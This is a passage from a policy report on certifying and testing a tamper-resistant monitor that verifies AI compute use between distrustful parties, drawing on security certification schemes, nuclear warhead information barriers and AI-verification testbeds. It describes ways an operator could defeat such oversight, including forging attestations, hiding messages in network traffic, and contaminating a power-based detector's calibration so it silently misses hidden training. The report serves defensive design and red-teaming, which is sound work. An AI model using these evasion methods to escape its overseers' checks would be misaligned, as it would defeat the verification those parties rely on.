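This certificate would leave several requirements uncovered. Completeness has become an assumption about the taps and the accelerator list, so the laboratory would not look for the ten hidden accelerators. The rule that no single supplier can produce a false "yes" depends on the other two computers in the room, and the limits on cost and installation time are not security functions. A buyer who saw only the words "EAL6 certified" might believe that the certificate covered the daily "yes", but it would cover only how one computer handles the records it receives. Patel warns that vendors can leave little to evaluate by moving one function after another into the assumptions, even if each move is reasonable.

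The parties could narrow the gap by having the taps evaluated too, which should be easier because they are fixed circuits without software. They can also build on existing certificates. The EU regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) defines a composite product as one that a laboratory evaluates together with an already certified product on which its security depends. If the signing module contained a certified security chip, the laboratory would not have to evaluate the chip from scratch.

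### The European scheme

Until recently, companies in the EU applied to national schemes, such as Germany's or Sweden's. The EU now has a single scheme, the EUCC. Certification bodies have been able to issue certificates under it since February 2025, according to the *EUCC* page by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to *One Year of EUCC* by the testing company atsec.

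The EUCC has two levels, based on resistance to attack. "Substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and 2, and "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to 5, so two products at the same level can differ widely in resistance. Certificates last up to five years, according to the laboratory CCLab. For AVA_VAN.4 and 5, the scheme normally accepts only certain kinds of products, mainly smart cards and hardware devices with a protective box. The monitor's signing module could qualify as a boxed device, but its developer would also need a certification body authorised to certify at the chosen level. The certification body atsec, for example, can issue certificates only up to AVA_VAN.4. Outside Europe, most countries in the international arrangement recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2 or for jointly written profiles, so the United States might give little weight to a European EAL6 certificate.

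### The American approach and FIPS 140-3

The US scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), no longer uses EALs. Every product in a category has to match the same protection profile exactly, with no requirements added or left out, which makes products easier to compare. Agencies need products evaluated this way for national security systems. A product can't be evaluated if no profile covers it, so somebody would first have to write one for oversight systems.

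The American approach also requires little resistance to attack. Patel explains that evaluators search public sources for known vulnerabilities, then test whether an attacker with basic skills, limited time and standard equipment could exploit them. This catches outdated software but gives little evidence that a system would withstand an attack by a state. A regulator that wanted stronger evidence would have to pay for a separate attack exercise.

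FIPS 140-3 would apply only to the monitor's signing module and encryptors. An accredited laboratory tests each cryptographic algorithm, then the whole module against one of the standard's four levels. A joint American and Canadian programme reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. In recent years many modules have waited more than a year for this review. Under NIST's schedule, certificates issued under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, cannot be used for new systems from 21 September 2026.

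Patel describes several reasons for delay. An algorithm certificate may cover the right software library but the wrong processor or key size. The monitor signs with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so its module would need valid certificates for both on its own processor. Evaluators also have to analyse the raw output of the physical noise source the module uses to generate random numbers. The chip supplier may refuse to explain that source, and the analysis can need more data than the device can store.

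Deleting old keys is also difficult. Flash memory spreads its writes over many cells, so a copy of a key may survive elsewhere on the chip after a program has erased it. The plan to replace the monitor's log key every week therefore works better if the module keeps the current key in memory that goes blank without power. That choice has to be made before the evaluation, because changing the hardware afterwards would mean starting the evaluation again.

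### New standards for AI data centres

A certificate for one computer doesn't cover the rest of the building. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* looks for assumptions in widely used security standards that don't hold for AI data centres. Several organisations are now writing more specific documents, and NIST (2026) put three of these on the programme of a workshop in July.

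The SL5 standard is the most demanding. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 as an addition to NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many American organisations already follow. Of its 43 controls, eleven protect systems and communications, nine protect the supply chain, five cover the purchase and development of equipment, and five protect the integrity of software. The other 13 mostly concern access, buildings and staff. Thiergart and colleagues chose controls that take years to prepare, so that by the target date of 2028 or 2029 developers could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

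The standard protects the data centre's owner, and parts of it would hinder an outside verifier. It forbids any external connection to the network that holds the most sensitive models, so even the monitor's line for hashes and verdicts would need an exception. It also lets the company's security chief approve the company's secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. For an oversight system it doesn't, because the prover would be approving its own rooms.

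Some of the controls would still help the monitor. One calls for continuous checks of attestations with a tamper-evident log, and another for tests on a sample of accelerators before the company accepts delivery. These tests would check that the chips reject unsigned firmware and that the host computer can't read their protected memory. A verifier could ask to attend the tests and receive the log's hashes. The standard's rules for secure rooms would suit the sealed room. They include having no windows, allowing no wireless devices and keeping at least two authorised people present at all times.

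RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which covers the middle of the scale, is closer to use. It adapts 262 controls from the same NIST catalogue to protect model weights against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 kinds of attack, and RAND expects that companies can introduce them in six to 12 months. These controls also protect the owner, so they could make it harder for one dishonest employee to tamper with the monitor, but not for a company whose managers had decided to cheat.

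RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for an SL5 data centre that runs finished models. The design combines strict partitions, data diodes and formally verified communication between the parts. The monitor could use the same building blocks, but RAND's design protects models against foreign states rather than producing evidence for an outside verifier.

NIST's own document, the draft SP 800-239, is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes threats and suggests remedies, but doesn't list controls for certifying a data centre. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff for other work. It discusses the lack of trust between customers, model owners and data centre operators, but doesn't include a regulator as a fourth party.

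In one short passage that comes closer to oversight, Guo and Tomlinson propose "verification-by-design", meaning continuous monitoring and compliance results that would give users, operators and exporters more reason to trust a data centre. They don't specify who would check the results or how to stop an operator from falsifying them. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. The draft is voluntary, but according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the US government has written earlier NIST publications into its contracts and could do the same with this one.

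The European standards body ETSI has gone furthest in specifying records. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that ETSI's specification, TS 104 033, requires platforms to protect AI logs from alteration or deletion. It also calls for a Model Bill of Materials, a verifiable record of how a developer built and trained a model. An auditor could use both, and a common format for them would make the monitor's approved list easier to maintain. But the platform's operator produces the records and controls the machines, so it could log false information and still protect the log as required.

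None of these documents yet covers an oversight system that has to withstand the data centre's owner. A regulator could use them for the surrounding security, but would still need a separate security target for the monitor.

### Certified products that failed

In 2017 researchers led by Matus Nemec showed that a certified software library in Infineon's security chips made weak RSA keys. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected identity cards, laptops and security tokens. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, which should be as random as possible. To find primes quickly, Infineon's library built each one with the formula

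p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes and the library chose only k and a at random. For a 512-bit key, M is the product of the first 39 primes. The library chose k from about 2^37 possibilities and a from about 2^62, so only about 2^99 primes could result, compared with roughly 2^248 ordinary primes of that length. The known structure also gave attackers a shortcut that made it unnecessary to try all 2^99. The researchers estimated that breaking a 1024-bit key would cost $40 to $80 and a 2048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. Anyone could recognise a weak key almost instantly from its public half.

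The chips had certificates at high assurance levels, with claimed resistance to attackers of high potential. Infineon said nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. The library used an unusual method but worked as intended, so testing it against its specification would not have exposed the flaw. To find it, the evaluators would have needed to question the formula itself.

The response was slow and confused. Janovsky and colleagues recount that an Austrian health provider warned EU members in June 2017, but the warning named only two affected products. Estonia, whose identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library, learned of the problem only at the start of September, shortly before elections with online voting. In November it suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards. Janovsky and colleagues later built a tool that searches certification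 documents for such connections between products. It linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 others that referred to them.

A second Infineon flaw shows that laboratories can also miss problems in their own area of expertise. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on the chips in YubiKey security keys and other products. A common kind of elliptic-curve signature requires modular inversion of a secret random number, and in Infineon's library the time this took varied with the secret. With a few minutes of physical access, Roche could measure the chip's electromagnetic signals and later calculate the private key. The equipment cost about €11,000.

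Roche estimated that the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations. Such evaluations of security chips are supposed to find leaks of this type. If the monitor's signing module had used this library, the prover could have copied the module's log key, but only after getting through its casing.

When Roche published, Infineon had written a correction, but as far as he knew it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Customers could therefore choose between certified software with a known flaw and corrected software without a certificate. Older YubiKeys could not receive a new version. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) warns that vendors may hesitate to improve the security of a certified product because changes invalidate the certificate.

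A product built from certified parts can still be insecure if its developer uses them incorrectly. Janovsky and colleagues trace the Minerva attack on a smart card to a certified cryptographic toolbox that offered two sets of functions, one protected against leaks and a faster one that was not. The card's maker had probably used the faster set by mistake. Likewise, a certificate for the chip inside the monitor's signing module would not prevent such a leak if the module's developer called an unprotected function.

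Some certified products have fallen to simple attacks. Patel cites a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. Nobody had thought of this attack during the evaluation. An evaluation can find only the attacks that evaluators think of and have time to try, and the company being evaluated usually chooses and pays the laboratory.

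The EU scheme is meant to improve the response to such discoveries. A certificate holder has to analyse how a new vulnerability affects its product and report to the certification body, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate. These rules would have helped Estonia only if someone had also traced which other products used the library.

### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues used software to match the products covered by 5,356 current and archived Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one published vulnerability for 362 of the products. Of these vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the certification date. The matching has errors (89% of a hand-checked sample of matches were correct), and it doesn't show whether a flaw was in a part of the product that the laboratory had not evaluated.

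They then compared assurance levels with vulnerabilities using a rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. The correlation between EAL and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02. The correlation with average severity was −0.28 for EAL and −0.34 for AVA_VAN. Products with higher levels therefore had about as many published flaws as products with lower levels, but their flaws tended to be less serious.

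This is modest evidence for demanding evaluations. It doesn't show that the evaluations caused the difference, because companies that pay for high levels may also build better products. The analysis also excludes smart cards, which often have high levels, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. The monitor's signing module is more like a smart card than like the products the analysis covers.

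Maintenance updates were a weak point. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 updates to products that had developed known vulnerabilities after certification. One update, issued three years after the certificate, fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to tell users to keep it switched off. Several relied on the claim that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part, and the reasoning for that claim is in a document that the public can't read. The parties to the monitor should require access to those documents, and to the laboratory's full technical report, before they agree to accept any certificate.

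## Certifying a system for parties that distrust each other

Two rival states could disagree about how far to trust a certificate even if both had the laboratory's full report, because one of the two governments licenses the laboratory and can put pressure on its staff. The National Security Agency, which also intercepts foreign communications, runs the US certification scheme. Western researchers have linked China's main evaluation centre to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service.

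Standards can also be suspect. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, recall the suspicion that the NSA deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. NIST had published the method as a standard, so a laboratory could have correctly certified that a product followed it even though the product was weak. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

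### Two checks on one device

Nuclear disarmament is the closest precedent. Inspectors would confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead by using an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows only a green or a red light. The host, the state that owns the warhead, checks that the barrier leaks nothing, and the inspector checks that its answer is genuine. In the example monitor, the prover corresponds to the host and the verifier to the inspector.

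In slides for a Norwegian study group, Tolk (2007) defined certification as the procedures that the owner of the measured items (the host) applies. Arms-control specialists call the inspector's check authentication. A "certified" device in this sense is one that the host believes is safe to use near its secrets, and its answers could still be false. A treaty on AI should define "certified", or a prover could truthfully announce that the monitor was certified before the verifier had examined it.

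Each side would like to be the last to inspect the device in private, and they can't both be. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way round this at Los Alamos National Laboratory. With ten copies of the example monitor's signing module, it would work like this:

1. Engineers from both sides design the module together. Neither side may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand.
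2. The prover examines all ten copies in private and keeps them under guard.
3. The verifier picks one copy at random to install and three to take home. Both sides seal the other six as spares.
4. The verifier dismantles its three copies and compares them with the design.
5. The two sides test the chosen copy together in the prover's building, then put it into service.

A dishonest prover could alter some copies during its private examination. Suppose it alters two, and the verifier always recognises an altered copy when it dismantles one. The verifier installs an altered copy with probability 2/10, and then takes home three genuine ones with probability 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7, or 2/3. The prover succeeds 13% of the time and is caught 53% of the time. In the remaining cases, both altered copies end up among the spares. Altering any other number gives the prover a lower chance of success.

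The roles can also be reversed. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the inspector supplies n copies and the host destroys all but two in testing. The paper gives the chance of an undetected malicious substitution as 2/[n(n − 1)], or 2.2% for ten copies. This assumes that the inspector alters exactly two copies and needs both to survive. If one bad copy is enough to steal a secret, the inspector can alter just one, and the chance that it survives is 2/n, or 20% for ten copies.

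Random choice doesn't help against a weakness in the shared design, because every copy has it. Both sides must also guard the copies between the examination and the end of the inspection, which MacArthur and colleagues warn can become cumbersome and expensive. They rely partly on reciprocity to discourage cheating, since the host of one visit will be the inspector on another. A company facing its regulator would not have that incentive, as two states with their own data centres would.

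### What the laboratories built

Designers have used two kinds of standard, attributes and templates. An attribute is a property that the barrier checks, such as whether the object contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. A template is a measurement of a reference warhead's radiation, which the barrier compares with the object's. Inspectors might pick the reference warhead at random from a deployed missile. A limit on training operations resembles an attribute, and the example monitor's approved list is a set of templates.

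Templates are easier to store for AI than for warheads. A radiation template contains secret design information, so someone has to keep it safe between visits. The monitor has to store only a model's hash, which reveals nothing useful about the weights. The verifier still has to know that the hash on the list belongs to the model that evaluators tested, just as a warhead inspector has to know that the reference warhead is genuine.

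Several countries have built working barriers. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, review most of the older ones in this table.

| System | Builders | What it checked | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS | Sandia, US | Gamma-ray template | Identified weapons and components at the Pantex plant |
| AMS/IB | Three US laboratories | Six plutonium attributes | Demonstration to Russian officials at Los Alamos, 2000 |
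| AVNG | Russian nuclear centre, with US support | Presence, mass and isotopes of plutonium | Demonstration with several kilograms of plutonium at Sarov, Russia, 2009 |
| Chinese system | China Academy of Engineering Physics | Six plutonium attributes | Completed in 2011 |
| UK–Norway barrier | The two countries together | Ratio of two plutonium isotopes | Measurements on plutonium at Dounreay, Scotland, 2012 |
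| IBX II | University researchers in Princeton and Hamburg | Gamma-ray template | Laboratory test with weak radioactive sources, 2019 |
| Analogue barrier | MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Absorption of neutrons by uranium | Laboratory test on enriched and depleted uranium, 2026 |

Measuring warheads turned out to be easier than certifying the measuring system for parties that distrust each other. TRIS compares only 16 numbers. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) traces TRIS to a system that Pantex has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of stored plutonium components. But at Pantex, the same party owned both the plutonium and the machine.

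The project between Britain and Norway came closest to joint equipment. It paired a state that has nuclear weapons with one that doesn't, so the team couldn't discuss anything that might help build a bomb. The team first used cobalt-60 in place of weapons material, according to the UK government. The engineers wrote the software twice, in a high-level language and in assembly code, to find out which was easier to check. Eight years into the project, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two countries, still described the information barrier as a research tool.

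A 2010 exercise also showed that a good device can achieve little on its own. Norwegian inspectors visited a British facility under a mock treaty, and the hosts withheld the building plans for security reasons. The inspectors left without knowing whether somebody could divert material by another route or trick the detector. A data centre's verifier would have the same problem with its taps if it couldn't see the cabling plans.

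Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, which concerns the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. States that trust each other very little can still be confident that they would notice cheating. An arrangement for overseeing AI should aim for this kind of confidence.

### Why nobody accepted them

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that almost thirty years of work had produced no viable and widely accepted system. No system had met both conditions for acceptance: the host would allow it to measure secret objects, and the inspector would have high confidence in the result, which might require the inspector to examine the equipment afterwards.

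The difficulty was the electronics, since most of the barriers used commercial processors and several used proprietary hardware or software. Yan and Glaser describe the inspector's fear that the host has hidden a switch that makes a fake warhead pass, and the host's fear that the inspector has hidden a channel that leaks the design. Kowitt and colleagues add that the parts of such processors, about 50 nanometres across, are far too small for X-ray imaging. Yan and Glaser also found no common standards for designing a barrier, and no agreed test object for comparing different countries' systems.

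The alternative is to use electronics that people can inspect. Kütt and Glaser built IBX II around an Apple IIe computer and its 6502 processor, which has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts had already reconstructed the whole circuit from photographs, and a chip designer in the 1970s could hardly have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later. The prototype took 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, at two to three minutes each, and clearly separated the two groups. But factories still make the 6502, so a cheater could substitute a doctored new one. To detect this, Kütt and Glaser planned to compare chips with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope.

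Kowitt and colleagues went further by removing the computer. Their barrier has about 500 separate parts, mostly resistors, capacitors, diodes and single transistors, that are large enough to X-ray or cut open. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and neutrons of different energies take different times to reach the detector. The circuit counts only those that arrive in two agreed periods, one for neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one for neutrons that it doesn't. The ratio of the counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. Only 15 parts carry the raw signal. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam is meant to keep even these counts from revealing the warhead's design.

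This is a promising result from a small test. The neutron source was unstable, and the main comparison uses only the two days when it was steady. Kowitt and colleagues did not check the detector, its power supply or the cables for tampering, and they define no procedure for certifying the device. They also acknowledge that someone could secretly insert a doctored part at the factory or during shipping.

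Simple electronics can do only a small part of the example monitor's work. Each group of 256 accelerators sends out about 96 megabytes a second, and a 6502 running at a million cycles a second couldn't keep up even if it hashed a byte in every cycle. But in the last step in the sealed room, a few transistors, all visible to the naked eye, could combine the three computers' verdicts and light a green lamp only if all three agreed.

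### The answer can leak too

A barrier without any backdoor can still reveal a secret through its pass/fail light. *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, by Reinhardt, Hamel and two colleagues at Sandia, analyses this leak. If X is the secret and Y is the light the inspector sees, a perfect barrier would satisfy p(X | Y) = p(X), meaning that the light never changes what the inspector believes about the secret. This holds exactly only if X and Y are independent, but a light that gives the inspector useful information about a warhead usually depends somewhat on the warhead's design.

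In one simulation, a container held one of two genuine objects that differed in one isotope. The host wanted to hide which object it was, which is one bit of information. With a badly chosen acceptance range, the pass or fail result revealed nearly 0.8 of that bit. A narrow range revealed very little and still helped the inspector detect fakes. Reinhardt and colleagues propose rating each design by the most it could reveal to any inspector, whatever that inspector already knew.

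The example monitor has a similar weakness. Suppose the list has two approved models, and model A causes a fault on 2% of days while model B never does. Running model A for a year would produce about seven days of "no result", which is within the allowance of ten. A verifier who knew these fault rates could tell which model the prover was using. The parties should therefore measure the fault rate for each model before they agree that the daily answer is harmless.

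### An intergovernmental certifier

The Trustless Computing Certification Body would certify systems in place of individual states. For AI, it would certify the equipment that handles compliance, access control, security monitoring and firmware updates. The initiative of the same name wants a group of states from different regions to found the body, at an average cost of 2 million Swiss francs each. In October 2024 the initiative counted nine states and three intergovernmental organisations as interested.

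*Trustless Computing Paradigms*, last updated in May 2024, sets out rules for certifying computer systems. Anybody could inspect the full design of every critical component, including processors and their firmware, without signing a confidentiality agreement. Five trained citizens would watch the six to eight most sensitive stages of chip production. Servers would be located in three countries from different military or intelligence alliances, and nobody could enter a server room without the approval of at least five randomly chosen citizens who were physically present. Outsiders could also test an identical copy of each server room.

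Ordinary people could watch the certification, as they watch the count in an election. They would be better at monitoring the rooms than the chips, because a citizen can see an engineer open the wrong cabinet but cannot see that somebody changed the dopants in a few transistors. Witnesses would make it harder to break procedure, but experts from several states would still have to examine the product.

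The Initiative welcomes the United States, China and Israel, but under its neutrality rule it will hold their applications until all three have applied. This prevents one of them from dominating the body early on, but it also lets any one of them keep the other two out by not applying. That is a problem because the monitor would most need to cover frontier AI in the United States and China.

### The dispute over lawful access

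Every service the body certified would include the lawful access planned for Seevik Net, the Initiative's secure device for officials. Each service would split keys and sensitive data among server rooms in at least three countries, so that no single room held a usable copy. For a domestic request, the citizens and a legal expert would check the court order. For a foreign request, a board of 15 eminent jurists would decide first. Providers would offer this access voluntarily, beyond what the law requires.

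The objection is that building in access for the police weakens a system. This access adds software, procedures, people and a store of keys that an attacker can exploit. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders misused the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

Guerreschi and Dhawan (2018), in *Case for a Trustless Computing Certification Body*, concede that a procedure for legal access brings an "inevitable added risk". They argue that today's products are weak largely because powerful states sabotage them to preserve their own ability to spy. A safe legal route, they say, would remove much of the motive for sabotage and make governments less likely to ban strong security. They conclude that users would face less risk overall than with any alternative if the access procedure had safeguards at least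 as good as those of the rest of the system.

The reply depends on how states would behave. An intelligence service with a legal way in would not be obliged to stop looking for secret ones, and many of its targets would be foreigners whose data no court would release. The argument is very weak for the example monitor. A detective does not need the monitor's log-signing key, and the parties can replace the key if it is lost, so they should leave this function out.

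### Open governance for guarantee processors

Aarne and Petrie also want an international body, but one that would set a standard for guarantee processors and supervise their production. It would probably start with an interim standard that used existing technology. For the permanent standard, states could examine an existing open design, write a new design together and justify every choice to each other, or build overlapping parts separately.

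The best arrangement for two hostile blocs is for each to build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The part that compares the outputs would need protection that both blocs trusted, perhaps one enclosure inside another, each from a different bloc. Smaller countries could rely on the device as long as the blocs didn't collude. In the example monitor, a mismatch should instead produce "no result" and leave the accelerators running, so a bloc acting alone could spoil a report but couldn't fake a "yes".

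The body could keep one representative of each major bloc in the factories, send chips to randomly chosen testing laboratories and publish its procedures. Aarne and Petrie would invite outside groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt the process, and reward those that succeeded. The body would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If ten devices had been altered, the sample would have only a 1% chance of including any of them.

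### Assurance levels for company audits

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as the starting point for frontier AI in general. The companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach AAL-2, in which auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.

Private auditors would do the work, under a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of US public companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This arrangement makes sense within one country, but China would have little reason to accept an auditor whose supervisor answered to the US government, whatever the level of the audit.

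Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. This idea would carry over to rival states. A certificate for the example monitor could name the firmware versions, the list of accelerators and the numbers on the seals. If any of these changed without both parties' signatures, the certificate would lapse and the next report would be "no result".

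### Who decides

| | Nuclear joint equipment | Trustless Computing Certification Body | Guarantee processors | AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the certifier | Nobody; each side does its own check | The member states | The member states, through an international body | An accreditation programme, under a supervisor with government-approved standards |
| Who may inspect | Both sides; an international agency can stand in for the inspector | Anybody can read the designs and test a copy of the server room | The body, member states and outside researchers with random samples | Accredited auditors; others get a summary |
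| Who can withdraw approval | Either side, by refusing to use the device | The body | The body for the standard; enough signatories together for the rules on the chips | The supervisor for an auditor; findings also lapse by themselves |
| What happens in a disagreement | No measurement takes place | The three cyber powers join together or wait | Existing rules may run for longer, or a basic set applies; a state that makes its own chips can leave | The company can correct facts, but the auditor decides |

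For two rival states, separate checks are the best starting point. Cankaya's design lets each side bring its own computers into the sealed room, so the only shared equipment is the taps, the optical parts and the signing module. Making ten or more copies of each and choosing among them at random would give both sides evidence without a certifier that both have to trust. An international body would matter more to a third state, which has no engineers in the room and has to rely on what others report.

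The weak point of separate checks is that either side could abuse its veto. If the verifier could reject the equipment whenever it liked, it could force inspections by producing "no result" for ten days, and a prover with something to hide could reject the equipment to switch the monitor off. The agreement could let either side suspend its approval at once but require it to show its evidence to a neutral panel within, say, five days. If the panel found no fault, the approval would resume. Otherwise, the parties would install a sealed spare while they looked for the cause.

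## Testing, running and repairing the system

Even if two parties examine every part of the monitor, the assembled system can still fail when 10,000 accelerators are running, so they need to test it in stages. They also need to sign the pass conditions beforehand, because otherwise a party that dislikes a result can argue that the test was unfair. The figures below are suggestions based on the requirement list.

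| Stage | Set-up | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | One tap, one signing module and the sealed room's three computers, working on records the testers made | All 3,000 planted records from unapproved models give "no"; every fault the testers cause gives "no result"; 100,000 honest records give a mismatch rate both parties accept |
| Adversarial test | The whole system on a few servers, attacked for a year by one team acting as the prover and another as the verifier | No attack produces a false "yes" repeatedly, and no secret gets out even once |
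| Pilot | One hall of 1,024 accelerators doing normal work for 90 days | No job stops because of the monitor; at most two days bring no result; the monitor finds undeclared work that testers run on ten accelerators |
| Wider use | The other halls, one at a time | Each hall has about the same fault rate as the pilot, and planted violations still give "no" |

By the sampling rule for clean checks, 3,000 detections in a row put the miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The planted records have to vary, because 3,000 copies of one trick test only that trick. If one in 10,000 honest records fails to reproduce, the testers would see about ten mismatches, enough to estimate the mismatch rate to within a factor of two.

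The monitor would probably fail the pilot's last condition at first, because ten accelerators can work together inside one rack without their traffic crossing a tap. Cankaya wants a red team to try, at every stage from the first prototype onwards, to run undeclared work at a significant scale on the monitored hardware and get the results out.

### Testbeds and pilots so far

Nobody has reported taking a complete system through these stages. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the closest plan. The company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The project is due to last 18 months and test claims about where the accelerators are, what jobs they run and which model is loaded.

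Each server has a control card that starts before the rest of the machine, checks the firmware of the other components and signs power readings. The processors and accelerators attest to the software and the model, while a programmable network card limits and measures traffic. A separate computer compares this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt linked to the previous one.

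The institute runs the attacks and doesn't show Lucid its test plan in advance. Its team will try to replace firmware chips, forge attestations, falsify power readings, hide messages in network traffic and tamper with the hardware. Both sides agree on the rules for publication before testing begins, and those rules cover negative results. Lucid has set four targets:

- The estimate of computing work from power readings is within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
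- The system detects an unauthorised move of the accelerators.
- It detects network traffic above the approved limit.
- Lucid fixes every flaw that the testers rate high or critical.

Lucid has not reported any results yet. The best feature of its plan is the separation of builder and attacker, but the targets are loose by the example monitor's standards. An error of 10% could hide the work of 1,000 accelerators in a data centre of 10,000, while the example monitor's limit is ten. The last target measures how well Lucid repairs what one team finds, so a second team might still find more. The system never keeps the full traffic, so a verifier couldn't use it to re-run last month's requests, although Lucid intends to develop re-running separately.

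Lucid Computing concedes that this is not a system for treaties and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. It also cites a status report in which the engineering firm Amodo Design judged that the security of the computers used for re-running, the secure installation of taps and physical security were behind schedule. Red-teaming of re-running had not begun. The example monitor depends on all of this work.

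Other facilities are smaller or at an earlier stage. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free access to a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results, but doesn't guarantee accelerators. RAND recommends piloting its design for a highly secure data centre, and SL5 Task Force promises prototypes for whole clusters in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

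NVIDIA's location tool is already far more widely used than any of these. That is evidence that operators can install such software at scale, but not that it withstands an operator who cheats. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave no start date for its new requirement, and that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates the tool is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

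Cryptographic proofs have improved faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves which model produced a reply. Anthropic and its partners tested it on a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100 proves about 110 tokens a second, so proving 3,000 replies of 1,024 tokens each would take about eight hours. Proving still takes about 72 times as long as generating the replies, measured per accelerator. The team doesn't promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and the code all match, so someone would have to check this before a verifier relied on the proofs.

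### Loud and silent failures

In a laboratory test for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 accelerator and recorded the current during the two permitted activities, answering requests and standing idle. He fitted a detector to these recordings alone, so it needed no examples of cheating. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. However, Kimpson used a small model and did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. The sample is also small enough that a miss rate of about 1.6% is compatible with the result.

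Kimpson then spoiled the reference recordings in different ways. When they contained only answer generation, the detector raised the alarm during 99.97% of idle time. He calls this a loud failure because the verifier would notice it at once. In another version, the recordings that set the alarm threshold included idle time, but those that defined normal work did not. This pushed the threshold so high that the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms, which a verifier would have taken for good behaviour.

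An operator can deliberately cause a silent failure. Adding 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the detector's threshold made the detector miss one way of running training alongside permitted work.

The usual remedy is a positive control, a test with work that should trigger the alarm. Kimpson's working detector flagged all the known training he gave it, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. But after the 90 seconds of contamination, the detector still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training while missing hidden training. A control therefore has to use the hardest-to-detect evasions the testers know.

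Similar drills could test the example monitor. The prover would run a harmless unapproved model on dates chosen by a third party, who would give both sides a hash of the dates in advance so that nobody could later pass off a real violation as a drill. A dishonest prover could behave well on those days, so drills are better at exposing a broken monitor than at catching a prover that cheats.

### Repairing certified software

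A certificate covers one version of a product, and evaluating a new version can take months. An attacker may be able to exploit a published flaw within days, so the parties need a way to change the software quickly without losing the evidence that it works.

They could ask the laboratory to examine only the change and whatever it affects. This suits planned improvements, but even a short evaluation would probably take weeks, because somebody has to schedule, do and review it.

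A faster way is to certify the update process in advance. Under the EU scheme, a certification body can approve a company's patching procedure along with the product. If a critical flaw then appears, the company may install a patch immediately, as long as it sends the patch to the laboratory within five working days. For a few days, the buyer relies on the procedure and the people who run it. Both parties could reduce that reliance for the monitor by re-checking the software's proof before they sign the new version.

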